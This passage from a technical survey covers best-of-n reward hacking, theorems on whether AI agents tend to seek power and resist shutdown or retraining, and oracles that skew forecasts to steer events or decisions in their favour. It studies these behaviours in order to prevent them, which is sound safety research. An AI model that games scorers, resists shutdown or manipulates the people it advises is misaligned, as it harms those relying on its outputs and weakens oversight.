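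They then tested best-of-n with n = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini. Compared with taking a single answer, choosing the best-scoring one lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent with the weakest of four reward models and raised it by 13.1 percent with the strongest.

Huang and colleagues also proposed a method that does not get steadily worse as n grows. It chooses at random among responses that score above a cutoff, favouring those with higher scores. It penalises departure from a base policy as measured by the χ² divergence, which the theorem on correlated proxies in the previous section also uses. With the weakest reward model, the method turned the loss of 5.6 percent into a gain of 0.9 percent, and with the strongest, it gained 12.4 percent. These results use the best penalty setting, and in the other tests many of the method's advantages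 over best-of-n were not statistically significant.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured a reward model by how often it misjudges a pair of ordinary responses. They measured success by win rate, which is how often the chosen response is truly better than an ordinary one, with ties counting half. They showed that with n candidates, the loss from the reward model's mistakes is at most about n times the pairwise error, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so the guarantee from pairwise accuracy weakens as candidates are added. If the reward model misjudges 0.2 percent of pairs, the bound is useful for ten candidates but worthless for 1,000.

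They fix this by having the system draw n responses and return a random one from the top n/M. This is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though the paper does not use the term. The loss from mistakes now depends on M instead of n, so developers can draw more responses without increasing that loss, but they still have to choose M.

Sriraman and Block also proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves nearly as high a win rate as any method can. They argue that win rate suits language models better than average reward, because developers usually learn about quality from comparisons. But win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one equally as losses, which matters for safety because a system could win 99 percent of its comparisons and cause a disaster in the rest.

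More recent experiments confirm that the effect of a large n depends on both the model and the scorer. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on GSM8K in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the best-scoring of 256 answers instead of a single answer.

| Reward model | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
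|---|---|---|---|
| **OASST-RM-2.1** | +4.23 | −0.51 | −1.50 |
| **Skywork-Reward-V2** | +23.71 | +15.92 | +3.11 |

Developers cannot detect the losses by watching the scores, because the average winning score kept rising with n even when accuracy fell.

Schweisthal and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16 good actions and eight bad ones, in which the bad ones made up 4 percent of draws and received inflated scores. Taking the highest-scoring of eight draws raised the average true value by 0.071, more than any other number of draws they tried, but taking the highest-scoring of 256 lowered it by 0.388. Only two of the bad actions, which together made up 1 percent of draws, scored higher than every good action. The chance that at least one of those two appears in n draws is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, which is about 8 percent for eight draws and about 92 percent for 256.

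One remedy is to improve the scorer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reports less reward hacking on maths and image questions after calibrating the weights of several reward models used together. Another is to choose n by checking a sample of answers against the truth. Schweisthal and colleagues developed a cautious rule that uses more than one draw only if there is strong enough evidence of an improvement. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker reward model, every n above 1 lowered accuracy. Picking the n with the highest estimated accuracy led to a harmful choice in 73 percent of trials, compared with 14 percent for the cautious rule. With the better reward model, however, the cautious rule gained 2.23 points, less than the 3.11 gained by always using 256 draws.

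The remaining 14 percent is well above the 5 percent that the rule would allow with unlimited data. Large values of n are hard to evaluate because few of the checked answers would have beaten so many others. With one checked answer for each of 3,973 problems, the effective sample size for best-of-256 was only about 25 answers.

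## Counting options in arguments about power-seeking

The more options an agent compares, the less likely it is to choose any particular one. If one of them is to shut down, this suggests that most goals would lead an agent to stay on. Suppose an agent cares only about the state it ends up in, and the reward for each state is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. With n alternatives to shutdown, each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is 1/2 with one alternative and 1/10 with nine.

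Arguments that AI agents will tend to seek power often rest on counting options. These arguments are meant to show how many goals would make an agent prefer to keep running, whereas Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button assumes the agent already has that preference.

### Reshuffling the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version. Its agents move among a finite number of states and receive a reward for each state they are in. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. The proof takes any reward function and counts the ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states, so it doesn't have to assume random rewards. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to shutdown and three other final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18.

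The proof takes each arrangement in which shutdown is best and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent can stay for good. Staying in that other state is now best. Different starting arrangements always produce different results, so the arrangements that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour ending up elsewhere. This holds for any reward function, provided that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run and has somewhere else to stay.

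A single swap guarantees only that the settings leading to shutdown don't outnumber the others. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that several separate swaps give a larger majority, and that the agent need not be optimal as long as changing its target changes its choice. In one example, a decision rule takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. Five swaps each turn the setting that leads to A into a different one that leads to B, so five settings lead to B and one leads to A. If a rule always chooses A, no swap can change its choice to B.

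Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the best the agent could achieve from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, and a position where the agent can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3. But an agent does not always choose the more powerful position. In one of their examples, one path leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3, yet the second path is twice as likely to be optimal because the first is a detour for most reward functions.

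In the opening example, the agent may at first have only two options, to shut down or stay on, with all nine alternatives reachable by staying on. These alternatives lower the chance of shutdown only if the agent can later choose among them. If staying on led to one of the nine at random, the agent would compare one reward with the average of nine. For rewards distributed symmetrically around their mean, shutdown would again be best with probability 1/2. The alternatives also make no difference to an agent that considers only the next state, because they lie beyond it.

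### Goals that fit the training

Because developers do not pick an agent's goals at random, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that fit the agent's training, meaning goals for which its behaviour in training was the best possible. Several goals can fit equally well. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

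Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else, and can reach only states it never visited in training. Training gave no information about the rewards of these states, so any reshuffling of those rewards among the states still fits the training.

The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state, which is a state that the agent can keep returning to. Suppose each step counts for half as much as the one before. A recurrent state that the agent never leaves then counts as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 visits, while shutdown counts as one. Take a goal that gives 5 for shutdown and 1 for each visit to the recurrent state:

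- before the swap, shutdown is worth 5 and staying on is worth 2, so the agent shuts down
- after the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and staying on is worth 10, so the agent stays on.

With n such recurrent states, every goal that favours shutdown can be matched with n goals that don't, and no two shutdown-favouring goals share a match. So at most 1/(n + 1) of the goals favour shutdown, which is 1/2 for one recurrent state and 1/10 for nine. As the agent gives more weight to the future, more of the recurrent states it can reach meet the conditions of the proof, so this upper bound falls.

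The true share can be far below this limit, even with a single alternative, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the recurrent state's reward many times. If the two rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and visits to the recurrent state add up to V, shutdown is better with probability 1/(2V). With the same two options, this probability falls from 1/4 when V is 2 to 1/200 when V is 100. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent that has shut down receives the shutdown reward at every later step too, so the probability with one alternative is still 1/2.

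The swap also requires non-negative rewards. Suppose shutdown gives −3 and each visit to the recurrent state gives −4, so staying on is worth −8. After the swap, shutdown is worth −4 and staying on is worth −6, so the agent shuts down both before and after the swap. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that every goal that fits the training is equally likely.

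### When do two outcomes count as different?

The figure of 1/10 depends on the nine alternatives having unrelated rewards. If the nine are near-copies with equal rewards under any plausible goal, they act as one alternative, and the probability that shutdown is best returns to 1/2. If they fall into three groups of copies, the probability is 1/4. The same problem arose with the human choosing from a long menu, where near-copies made the menu look more demanding than it was.

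Outcomes can also be similar without being copies. In the table below, all ten rewards follow the same bell curve. The reward for shutdown is independent of the others, while the rewards for the nine alternatives are correlated with one another to varying degrees.

| Correlation among the nine alternatives | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| **0** | 10% |
| **0.5** | 21% |
| **0.9** | 37% |
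| **1** | 50% |

Near-copies break the step in the proofs that pairs goals by swapping rewards. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one copy, while leaving the other copies alone, produces a goal that assigns different rewards to identical outcomes. If no agent would have such a goal, it falls outside the set of possible goals, and the pairing fails. The theorems remain correct for the sets of goals they cover, but those sets include many goals that no agent is likely to have.

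Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. With 90 dream states, nine states outside and independent rewards, the best state lies in Dreamland with probability 90/99, or about 91 percent. The argument for expecting resistance to shutdown now implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

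Defenders of the argument could accept this conclusion, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a capable agent would see that all the dream states are much the same. This reply is more plausible, but it no longer relies on counting states, because defenders must then show that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to the agent. They may well differ in such ways, since many goals concern things in the world that an agent can affect only while it is running, and few concern which dream state it is in. But that is a claim about the content of goals, and the number of states does not establish it.

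### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an artificial agent's desires might be random and asks what we could predict if they were. The desires assign a value to each way the world could turn out. These values are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. Each outcome includes the agent's own choice, so the agent may care about how a result came about as well as the result itself.

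Gallow proved that in a single choice between any two options, each is equally likely to be better, so surviving has no advantage over being destroyed, and gaining resources has none over losing them. With three or more options, the agent is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, if the values of outcomes follow the same bell curve. An uncertain option is worth an average of several independent values, and averages tend to lie near the middle, so the option is less likely to be either the best or the worst available.

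For example, suppose two options each have a guaranteed result, and a third leads to one of two other results on a coin toss. The agent chooses each guaranteed option about 35 percent of the time and the coin toss about 30 percent. Gallow also proved that with n options, each is best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 percent for three options and about 0.2 percent for ten.

This bias can favour shutdown. Gallow suggests that keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than shutting it down. Suppose shutdown has one certain result, and each of nine alternatives is equally likely to lead to any of four results of its own. Shutdown is then best about 24 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if every option has a certain result. As the alternatives become even less predictable, the figure approaches 50 percent.

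A sequence of choices creates a different bias. Suppose an agent is offered a different one of ten prizes each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If its desires are random, there is only a 10 percent chance that it prefers the first prize to all the others, so it passes up the first prize 90 percent of the time. More generally, such an agent tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later.

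Gallow warns against equating this with a drive to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of being killed. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so an agent with random desires will probably play despite the risk of death. The two biases can also conflict, because actions that lead to more choices often leave more to chance. Gallow told a critic that it is difficult to say which bias prevails in a particular decision.

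Gallow also found a bias towards keeping one's present desires. An agent that keeps them can later choose whichever of two results it prefers. If it changes them, it will choose according to its new desires instead. Since the agent compares the better of two values with a single value, it keeps its desires two times in three when all three values come from the same distribution. This gives some support to the fear that an agent would resist retraining. But Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that a superintelligent agent would cause a catastrophe by default. A bias can make an action more likely than each alternative but still unlikely overall.

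### Keeping shutdown as an option

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the best reply to the objections about counting. It compares positions by what the agent could bring about from each, so it does not rely on the number of states. An agent that is still running can do nothing, which has roughly the same result as being off, but it can also bring about other results. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore never loses by staying on, whatever it wants, and it gains if it prefers one of the other results.

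Suppose a running agent can switch itself off later without penalty, and there is one alternative to being off. Half of agents with random goals prefer the alternative, so they stay on. The rest prefer being off and are indifferent between shutting down now and later. If they decide by coin toss, 75 percent of all agents stay on. With nine unrelated alternatives, 95 percent stay on, but with nine exact copies of one alternative, the share is again 75 percent. Near-copies therefore weaken the tendency to stay on but do not remove it.

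Tarsney proved that this tendency exists under any distribution of goals that meets three conditions: it treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals, and almost never produces an agent that values everything equally. This is consistent with Gallow's result for pairs because the two define outcomes differently. Tarsney counts refusing to shut down and then doing nothing as the same outcome as obeying, while Gallow counts them as different outcomes, either of which an agent might prefer. An agent that cares about obeying people would not regard a later shutdown as a perfect substitute for shutting down when told to. Tarsney's version suits agents that care only about results, and even then it requires some idealisation.

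Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

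| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes** | 100% chance of satisfaction | 92% |
| **Agent satisfied with only one outcome** | 11% | 25% |

Which position an agent prefers depends on how hard it is to please. The prediction becomes stronger as one position approaches absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would have little reason to prefer another position. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good answer to anyone reassured that near-copies bring the probability back to 1/2. However, Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

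### How training weights the goals

Thorstad's main objection is that counting goals is a poor way to predict which goals an agent will have. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad imagines a person who comes across someone else's unattended pet albino snake. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it, or use it to frighten children. A decent person would walk away, and adding more bad options would hardly change that. The person has never met an albino snake but has learned not to steal. Thorstad argues that capable AI models similarly learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to cases outside their training. If so, the goals that fit the training are not all equally likely, and the central assumption of Krakovna and Kramar's argument fails.

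This is a strong objection to treating the share of goals as a probability. Turner and colleagues point out that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad also notes that preferring to stay on is far from being willing to disempower humanity. Money would help most people reach their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things.

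The objection does not show that training will produce the right goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a capable agent may know exactly what people want and still not pursue it. It also argues that useful training processes can often be retargeted to produce agents with many different goals. Thorstad accepts that current training may include few shutdown requests and that adding more would improve safety. If nothing in an agent's training resembled its own shutdown, its experience with theft may be a poor guide to how it will treat being shut down.

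The dispute is therefore about weights. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown has n partners produced by swaps, and training makes each partner w times as likely as the original goal. If these are the only possible goals, the probability that the agent's goal favours shutdown is

1 / (1 + nw).

Equal weights (w = 1) give the original result of 1/10 for nine alternatives. If training makes each partner a thousandth as likely (w = 0.001), the result is 99.1 percent for nine alternatives but 50 percent for 1,000. Thorstad's snake example suggests that w should also fall as the list grows, because a lesson such as "do not steal" rules out many bad options at once.

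Suppose developers train many agents, offer each a choice between shutting down and one alternative, and find that 99 percent prefer to shut down. This result fits at least two accounts of what training did. In the first, each further alternative adds a separate risk of the same size (w = 1/99). In the second, training either teaches an agent to accept shutdown or fails to, and the number of alternatives makes no difference.

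| Alternatives to shutdown | Prefer shutdown if each alternative adds a risk | Prefer shutdown if the lesson is general |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 99% | 99% |
| **9** | 92% | 99% |
| **1,000** | 9% | 99% |

The two-option test cannot distinguish between these accounts. To do that, developers would have to test agents on choices with more options, where the options differ in ways that could matter to an agent, and in situations unlike those it was trained on.

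## Honest predictions with two outcomes and with three

Some researchers hope to avoid the dangers of goal-directed agents by building an AI that only makes predictions, often called an oracle. People would ask it what is likely to happen and then decide for themselves what to do. An oracle still chooses which prediction to give. If its designers reward accuracy and its predictions affect events, it may be able to raise its score by changing those events.

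### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. Suppose a forecaster gives n possible outcomes the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and outcome i occurs. Two common rules are:

- **Logarithmic:** log pᵢ
- **Quadratic:** 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot raise their expected score by reporting something other than their real beliefs. It is strictly proper if any other report lowers the expected score. Both rules are strictly proper, and developers use the logarithmic one to train language models to predict text.

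The quadratic rule shows why honesty pays. If the real probabilities are q₁ to qₙ, the expected score equals

(q₁² + … + qₙ²) − [(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²].

The first part measures how predictable the world is. With two outcomes, it is 0.5 if they are equally likely, 0.82 if the odds are 90 to 10, and 1 if one of them is certain. The second part is a penalty for inaccuracy, which is zero only if the forecast matches the real probabilities. As long as the forecast cannot change those probabilities, the penalty is all the forecaster can affect, so honesty is best.

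### Forecasts that change what they predict

If a newspaper's AI predicts a run on a bank, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to define honesty for forecasts that can affect the outcome. Let f(p) be the real probabilities after the forecaster has announced p. An honest forecast is a fixed point, f(p) = p, so it is still accurate after everyone has heard it. The bank example has three fixed points, at a 10, 60 and 90 percent chance of a run.

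The best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability x that a shop will sell out of a toy, and a higher forecast makes customers hurry to buy it, so that the real probability becomes 0.525 + 0.25x. The only honest forecast is the fixed point, 70 percent, and its expected quadratic score is 0.58. If the forecaster says 80 percent, the real probability rises to 72.5 percent. The inaccuracy lowers the expected score by about 0.011, but the outcome is also more predictable, which raises the score by about 0.021. The result is 0.59, the highest expected score of any forecast.

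Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found that forecasters with this kind of influence exaggerate in whichever direction the event already leans. When a confident forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, for example because a candidate's supporters stay at home, they err in the other direction. Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed fee and charging them when an audit finds them inaccurate, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to impose such a charge on an algorithm.

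### Why two outcomes are manageable

With two outcomes, a forecast is a single number x, the probability of one of them. Let G(x) be the expected score for honestly reporting x, and g(x) the slope of that curve. Under any proper rule, a forecaster who reports x when the real probability is q expects

G(x) + g(x)(q − x).

This is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at x. The curve bends upwards, so it never lies below such a line, and honesty is best when q is fixed. If q depends on the forecast, so that q = f(x), setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives the error in the best forecast:

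x − f(x) = f′(x) × g(x)/g′(x).

Here f′(x) is the forecaster's influence, g(x) is the gain from making the event more likely, and g′(x) is how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. The error is zero only if the influence or the gain is zero at that point. This let Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of randomly drawn influences, the best forecast is almost never exactly honest, excluding forecasts that give an outcome zero probability.

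The formula also implies that we can reduce the error by making g′ much larger than g everywhere. The exponential curve g(x) = e^(Kx) does this when K is large, because g/g′ is 1/K at every probability. The forecaster receives e^(Kx)(1 − x + 1/K) if the event happens and e^(Kx)(1/K − x) if it does not. If a change in the forecast moves the real probability by at most L times as much, the error is at most L/K. In the toy shop L is 0.25, so K = 25 keeps the error within one percentage point. The best forecast is then about 71.3 percent, and the real chance is about 70.3 percent.

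Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with two outcomes and any given limit on the forecaster's influence, designers can choose a proper scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to honest as they like.

However, the stakes under this rule vary enormously with the real probability. With K = 25, the same small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 270,000 times as much when the real probability is 75 percent as when it is 25 percent. Halving the permitted error to half a percentage point raises that ratio to about 72 billion. An AI trained with such a rule might learn to be careful about high probabilities and almost ignore low ones. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that under every rule with a comparable guarantee, the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

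The exponential rule also gives the best scores to honest forecasts of high probabilities, so the newspaper's AI would announce a 90 percent chance of a bank run and help cause it. The mirror image of the rule would favour the 10 percent forecast. Depositors would much prefer that forecast, though both are accurate.

### Why three outcomes are not

With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives the same guarantee. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any level of influence, there is an error that designers cannot rule out with any scoring rule. When the influence is small, this error grows at least in proportion to it.

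The problem with three outcomes comes from the extra directions in which a forecast can move, not from the number of possible forecasts. A forecaster with two outcomes can already name any probability from 0 to 1, but those forecasts all lie on a line. Forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle. Contour lines on the triangle connect forecasts with the same honest score G, so a forecaster can move along a contour without changing G, as well as in directions that raise or lower it.

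Suppose an election has candidates A, B and C, and that at the current odds the honest score rises with C's chance of winning and hardly depends on how the remaining probability is split between A and B. The forecaster shifts a few points from A to B, which hardly affects the honest score. Voters react by moving towards C. The forecast is now inaccurate, but the real probabilities have changed in a way that raises the honest score.

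The gain from this is roughly the steepness of the landscape times the influence times the size of the shift. The loss from the sideways misreport is also proportional to the steepness, but it depends on how sharply the contour bends, so it is small where the contour is nearly straight. The exponential trick no longer works, because a rule that makes the landscape steeper raises the gain and the loss together.

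Only sharply curved contours would heavily penalize every sideways lie, and they cannot fit everywhere in the triangle. The proof draws a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle and picks a contour that encloses it and touches it at one point. The contour cannot turn sharply where it touches the circle, so it always has a fairly straight stretch along which a forecaster could gain by lying. The problem does not arise with two outcomes, because predictions then fall on a line, which has no sideways direction.

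When the influence is slight, the proven minimum error is about 0.013 times the influence, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the real probabilities. With an influence of 0.1, this is like moving about a tenth of a percentage point from one outcome to another. The theorem shows that designers can't eliminate the error by choosing a better rule, but it doesn't show that the error has to be large.

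### How large the errors were in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated typical errors by simulating forecasts with five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random linear influences and calculated the best-scoring forecast for each. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the mean error was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The error was above 0.138 in a quarter of these runs. The mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152.

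Random influences are a poor guide to how much a real forecast affects events, so these figures are mainly evidence that substantial errors are easy to produce. The researchers judged the problem to be about as serious with five outcomes as with two. This is compatible with their theorems, because the theorems concern the best rule designers could find, and forecasts made under an ordinary rule are already dishonest with two outcomes.

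### Training that does not reward steering

Designers can get honest forecasts about any number of outcomes by changing what the training optimises. The training improves the forecast while treating the real probabilities as fixed, then lets the probabilities respond to the new forecast, and repeats. In the toy shop, a forecaster that starts at 0 percent would move to 52.5, then 65.6, 68.9 and 69.7, approaching the honest forecast of 70. This works from any starting point if the influence L is below 1.

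When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 60 percent end at 10 percent, and those that start above it end at 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a scoring rule that rewards the forecaster for picking a particular fixed point, although the process could still reach the bad fixed point.

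They describe some other methods with a similar effect:

- **Learning from sampled outcomes.** The system makes a forecast, observes what happens and adjusts its forecast to fit, without calculating how the forecast affected the outcome.
- **Minimising regret.** The designers compare the system with an expert who knows the real probabilities that its forecasts produced. Under mild conditions, its average shortfall in score vanishes exactly when its average error does.
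- **Prediction markets.** Many traders make forecasts, and only the weighted average affects events. A trader with 1 percent of the weight has about 1 percent of the influence, so the limit on that trader's error is a hundredth of what it would be for a single forecaster.

These methods can fail if some other part of the process rewards steering. For example, developers might train several systems by the first method and keep the one with the highest total score. They would then be selecting for forecasts that make the world more predictable.

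### Forecasts that choose an action

Forecasts often influence events because people act on them. One way to remove that influence is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible action, and then choose one. The forecaster no longer has to guess how people will react, but it can still affect which action they choose.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains the difficulty with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010). In a medical version of the example, a clinic has two treatments and will use whichever has the higher predicted chance of a cure. It pays the forecaster by the logarithmic scoring rule, applied to the prediction for the treatment it uses.

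| | Real chance of a cure | Expected score for an honest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A** | 50% | −0.693 |
| **Treatment B** | 25% | −0.562 |

If the forecaster is honest about both treatments, the clinic uses A and the forecaster expects a score of −0.693. If it claims that A cures only 20 percent of patients, the clinic uses B and the forecaster expects −0.562. Nobody discovers the lie, because the clinic never tries A. The forecaster has steered the clinic to B, the worse treatment, because B's results are easier to predict.

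Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this when the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so an honest forecast of a 25 percent cure rate earns the same expected score as one of 75 percent. The rule therefore gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the better treatment.

This failure can occur with only two actions and two outcomes. This is the smallest possible case, because with one action there would be nothing to steer. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) attributes the problem to the combination of always following the advice and observing only the chosen action's result.

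The known ways to keep a single forecaster honest are demanding. The clinic could pay the forecaster in proportion to how well patients do, but then the designers have to specify how much every outcome is worth, which is the same difficulty that makes other rewards hackable. The clinic could also choose its actions at random. According to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), the decision rules that preserve honesty are those that give every action some chance of being chosen. Randomizing becomes less acceptable as the number of actions grows, because a longer list is more likely to include an action that nobody should ever choose at random.

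### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. The two resulting scores sum to zero, so a more predictable world benefits neither forecaster. The clinic believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

If both forecasters are honest, the first has a net score of 0. If the second is honest but the first claims that A cures 20 percent, the clinic believes the second and uses A anyway. The first forecaster's expected score under the logarithmic rule is then −0.916, while its rival's is −0.693, so it has an expected net loss of 0.223. If the first claims that B cures 60 percent, the clinic uses B, and the first forecaster's expected net loss is about 0.253.

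The general proof works the same way. In any equilibrium, each forecaster's expected score is 0. Suppose one forecaster makes an action look better than the best action really is, and the decision maker takes it. The other can then report honestly on that action without changing the choice, and expect a positive score. If one forecaster understates the best action, the other can report it honestly, get it chosen and again expect a positive score. So in equilibrium both are honest about the best action, and the decision maker takes it. Hudson also proved that any symmetric rule that achieves this must be zero-sum.

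This result holds for any finite number of actions and outcomes. A longer list of actions can even help. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what they order there. Listing individual dishes leaves less room for influence. The decision maker can search a long list quickly by comparing its two halves, keeping the better half and repeating, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. Hudson also gives a method that needs only one comparison, after a separate forecaster has predicted which action will win.

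The guarantee does not cover forecasts about actions that nobody takes, which can still be somewhat inaccurate because they are not scored. The proofs also assume that all the forecasters know the same things. That assumption is more plausible for two copies of one AI model than for two human experts, and Hudson leaves forecasters with different information to later research.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and designed the training to reward forecasters for influencing the simulated user's choice. Without competition, forecasts about the chosen action became very accurate, but accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's results also stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the user did better.

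In a second experiment, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the manipulation faster than training in which manipulation brought no benefit. This is mildly encouraging, because the theory assumes that the forecasts agree exactly, and these did not. But the environment was tiny, and we can't infer from it how a capable model would behave when it advises real people.

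### What a third forecaster changes

When forecasters disagree, always believing the more favourable forecast is awkward, and a decision maker might prefer to take the average. Hudson proved that averaging works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition, which every expected-utility maximiser meets. Averaging can fail with three forecasters.

Suppose treatment A cures 80 percent of patients and B cures 70 percent. All three forecasters say 10 percent for A and 70 percent for B, so the clinic uses B and everyone's net score is 0. If one forecaster instead claimed 100 percent for A and 0 for B, the averages would be 40 percent for A and about 47 percent for B, and the clinic would still use B. No single forecaster can get A chosen, and none can improve their score by being dishonest about B, so the clinic keeps using the worse treatment.

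With only two forecasters, one could break this deadlock by reporting A honestly at 80 percent and B at 0. The averages would be 45 percent for A and 35 percent for B, so the clinic would use A, and the forecaster who was honest about A would win. It would not be penalized for its false report about B, because the clinic would not use B.

Two of the three forecasters could do the same if they coordinated. If both report 80 percent for A and 0 for B, the averages are about 57 percent for A and 23 percent for B, and both forecasters profit at the third one's expense. Hudson proved that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate this way.

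It also helps if the clinic picks one forecaster at random and follows that forecaster's advice, because anyone who reports honestly on both treatments gains whenever the clinic picks them and loses nothing otherwise. The damage here comes from adding a forecaster, not an action or an outcome, and it occurs when the clinic averages the forecasts but not when it believes the more favourable one.

### Choosing which outcomes to ask about

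If designers merge outcomes into yes-or-no questions to avoid the problem with three outcomes, they can hide what a decision depends on. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software.

| | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exceeds target** | 10 | 5% | 45% |
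| **Meets target** | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| **Minor failure** | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| **Major failure** | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is worth 7.6 on average and the new software 7.45, so the company should keep the old one. If it merges the two kinds of success and treats them as equally likely, it reaches the same decision. If it also merges the two kinds of failure, leaving only "success" and "failure", the old software appears to be worth 7.4 and the new one 7.75, so the company wrongly switches to the new software even though every forecast was honest.

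A decision maker could ask an expert for the simplest list of outcomes that leaves out nothing important. Hudson and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can reliably get this from a single agent, because the decision maker can't tell what a short list omits. Two agents can provide it together if the first proposes a way to group the outcomes and the second may split the groups further. Both have a reason to keep the list simple, but if a split changes the decision, the second agent gains and the first loses more than it could have gained by keeping the list simple. In equilibrium, the first agent proposes a simplest grouping for which no further split would change the decision. In the software example, such a grouping must separate minor failures from major ones.

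Hudson and colleagues tried a version of this on computer code. They asked Claude Opus 5 for tests that would help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better without seeing either. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Telling the model to act as if it were competing under these rules led to fewer tests and more accurate decisions than the ordinary prompts. No second agent took part, so the experiment shows that the description of the competition is a useful instruction, but provides little evidence about whether the competition itself would restrain a dishonest model.

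## Decision theory when each option changes the evidence

A choice can be evidence about events that it does not change, which makes it harder to say which option is best. An expected-utility maximiser with fixed probabilities assigns each option one expected utility, which does not change when options are added. If the probabilities depend on which option the agent supposes it will choose, each supposition gives a different set of expected utilities. Philosophers have found a plausible rule for combining these sets when there are two options, but extending it to three is difficult.

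### Newcomb's problem

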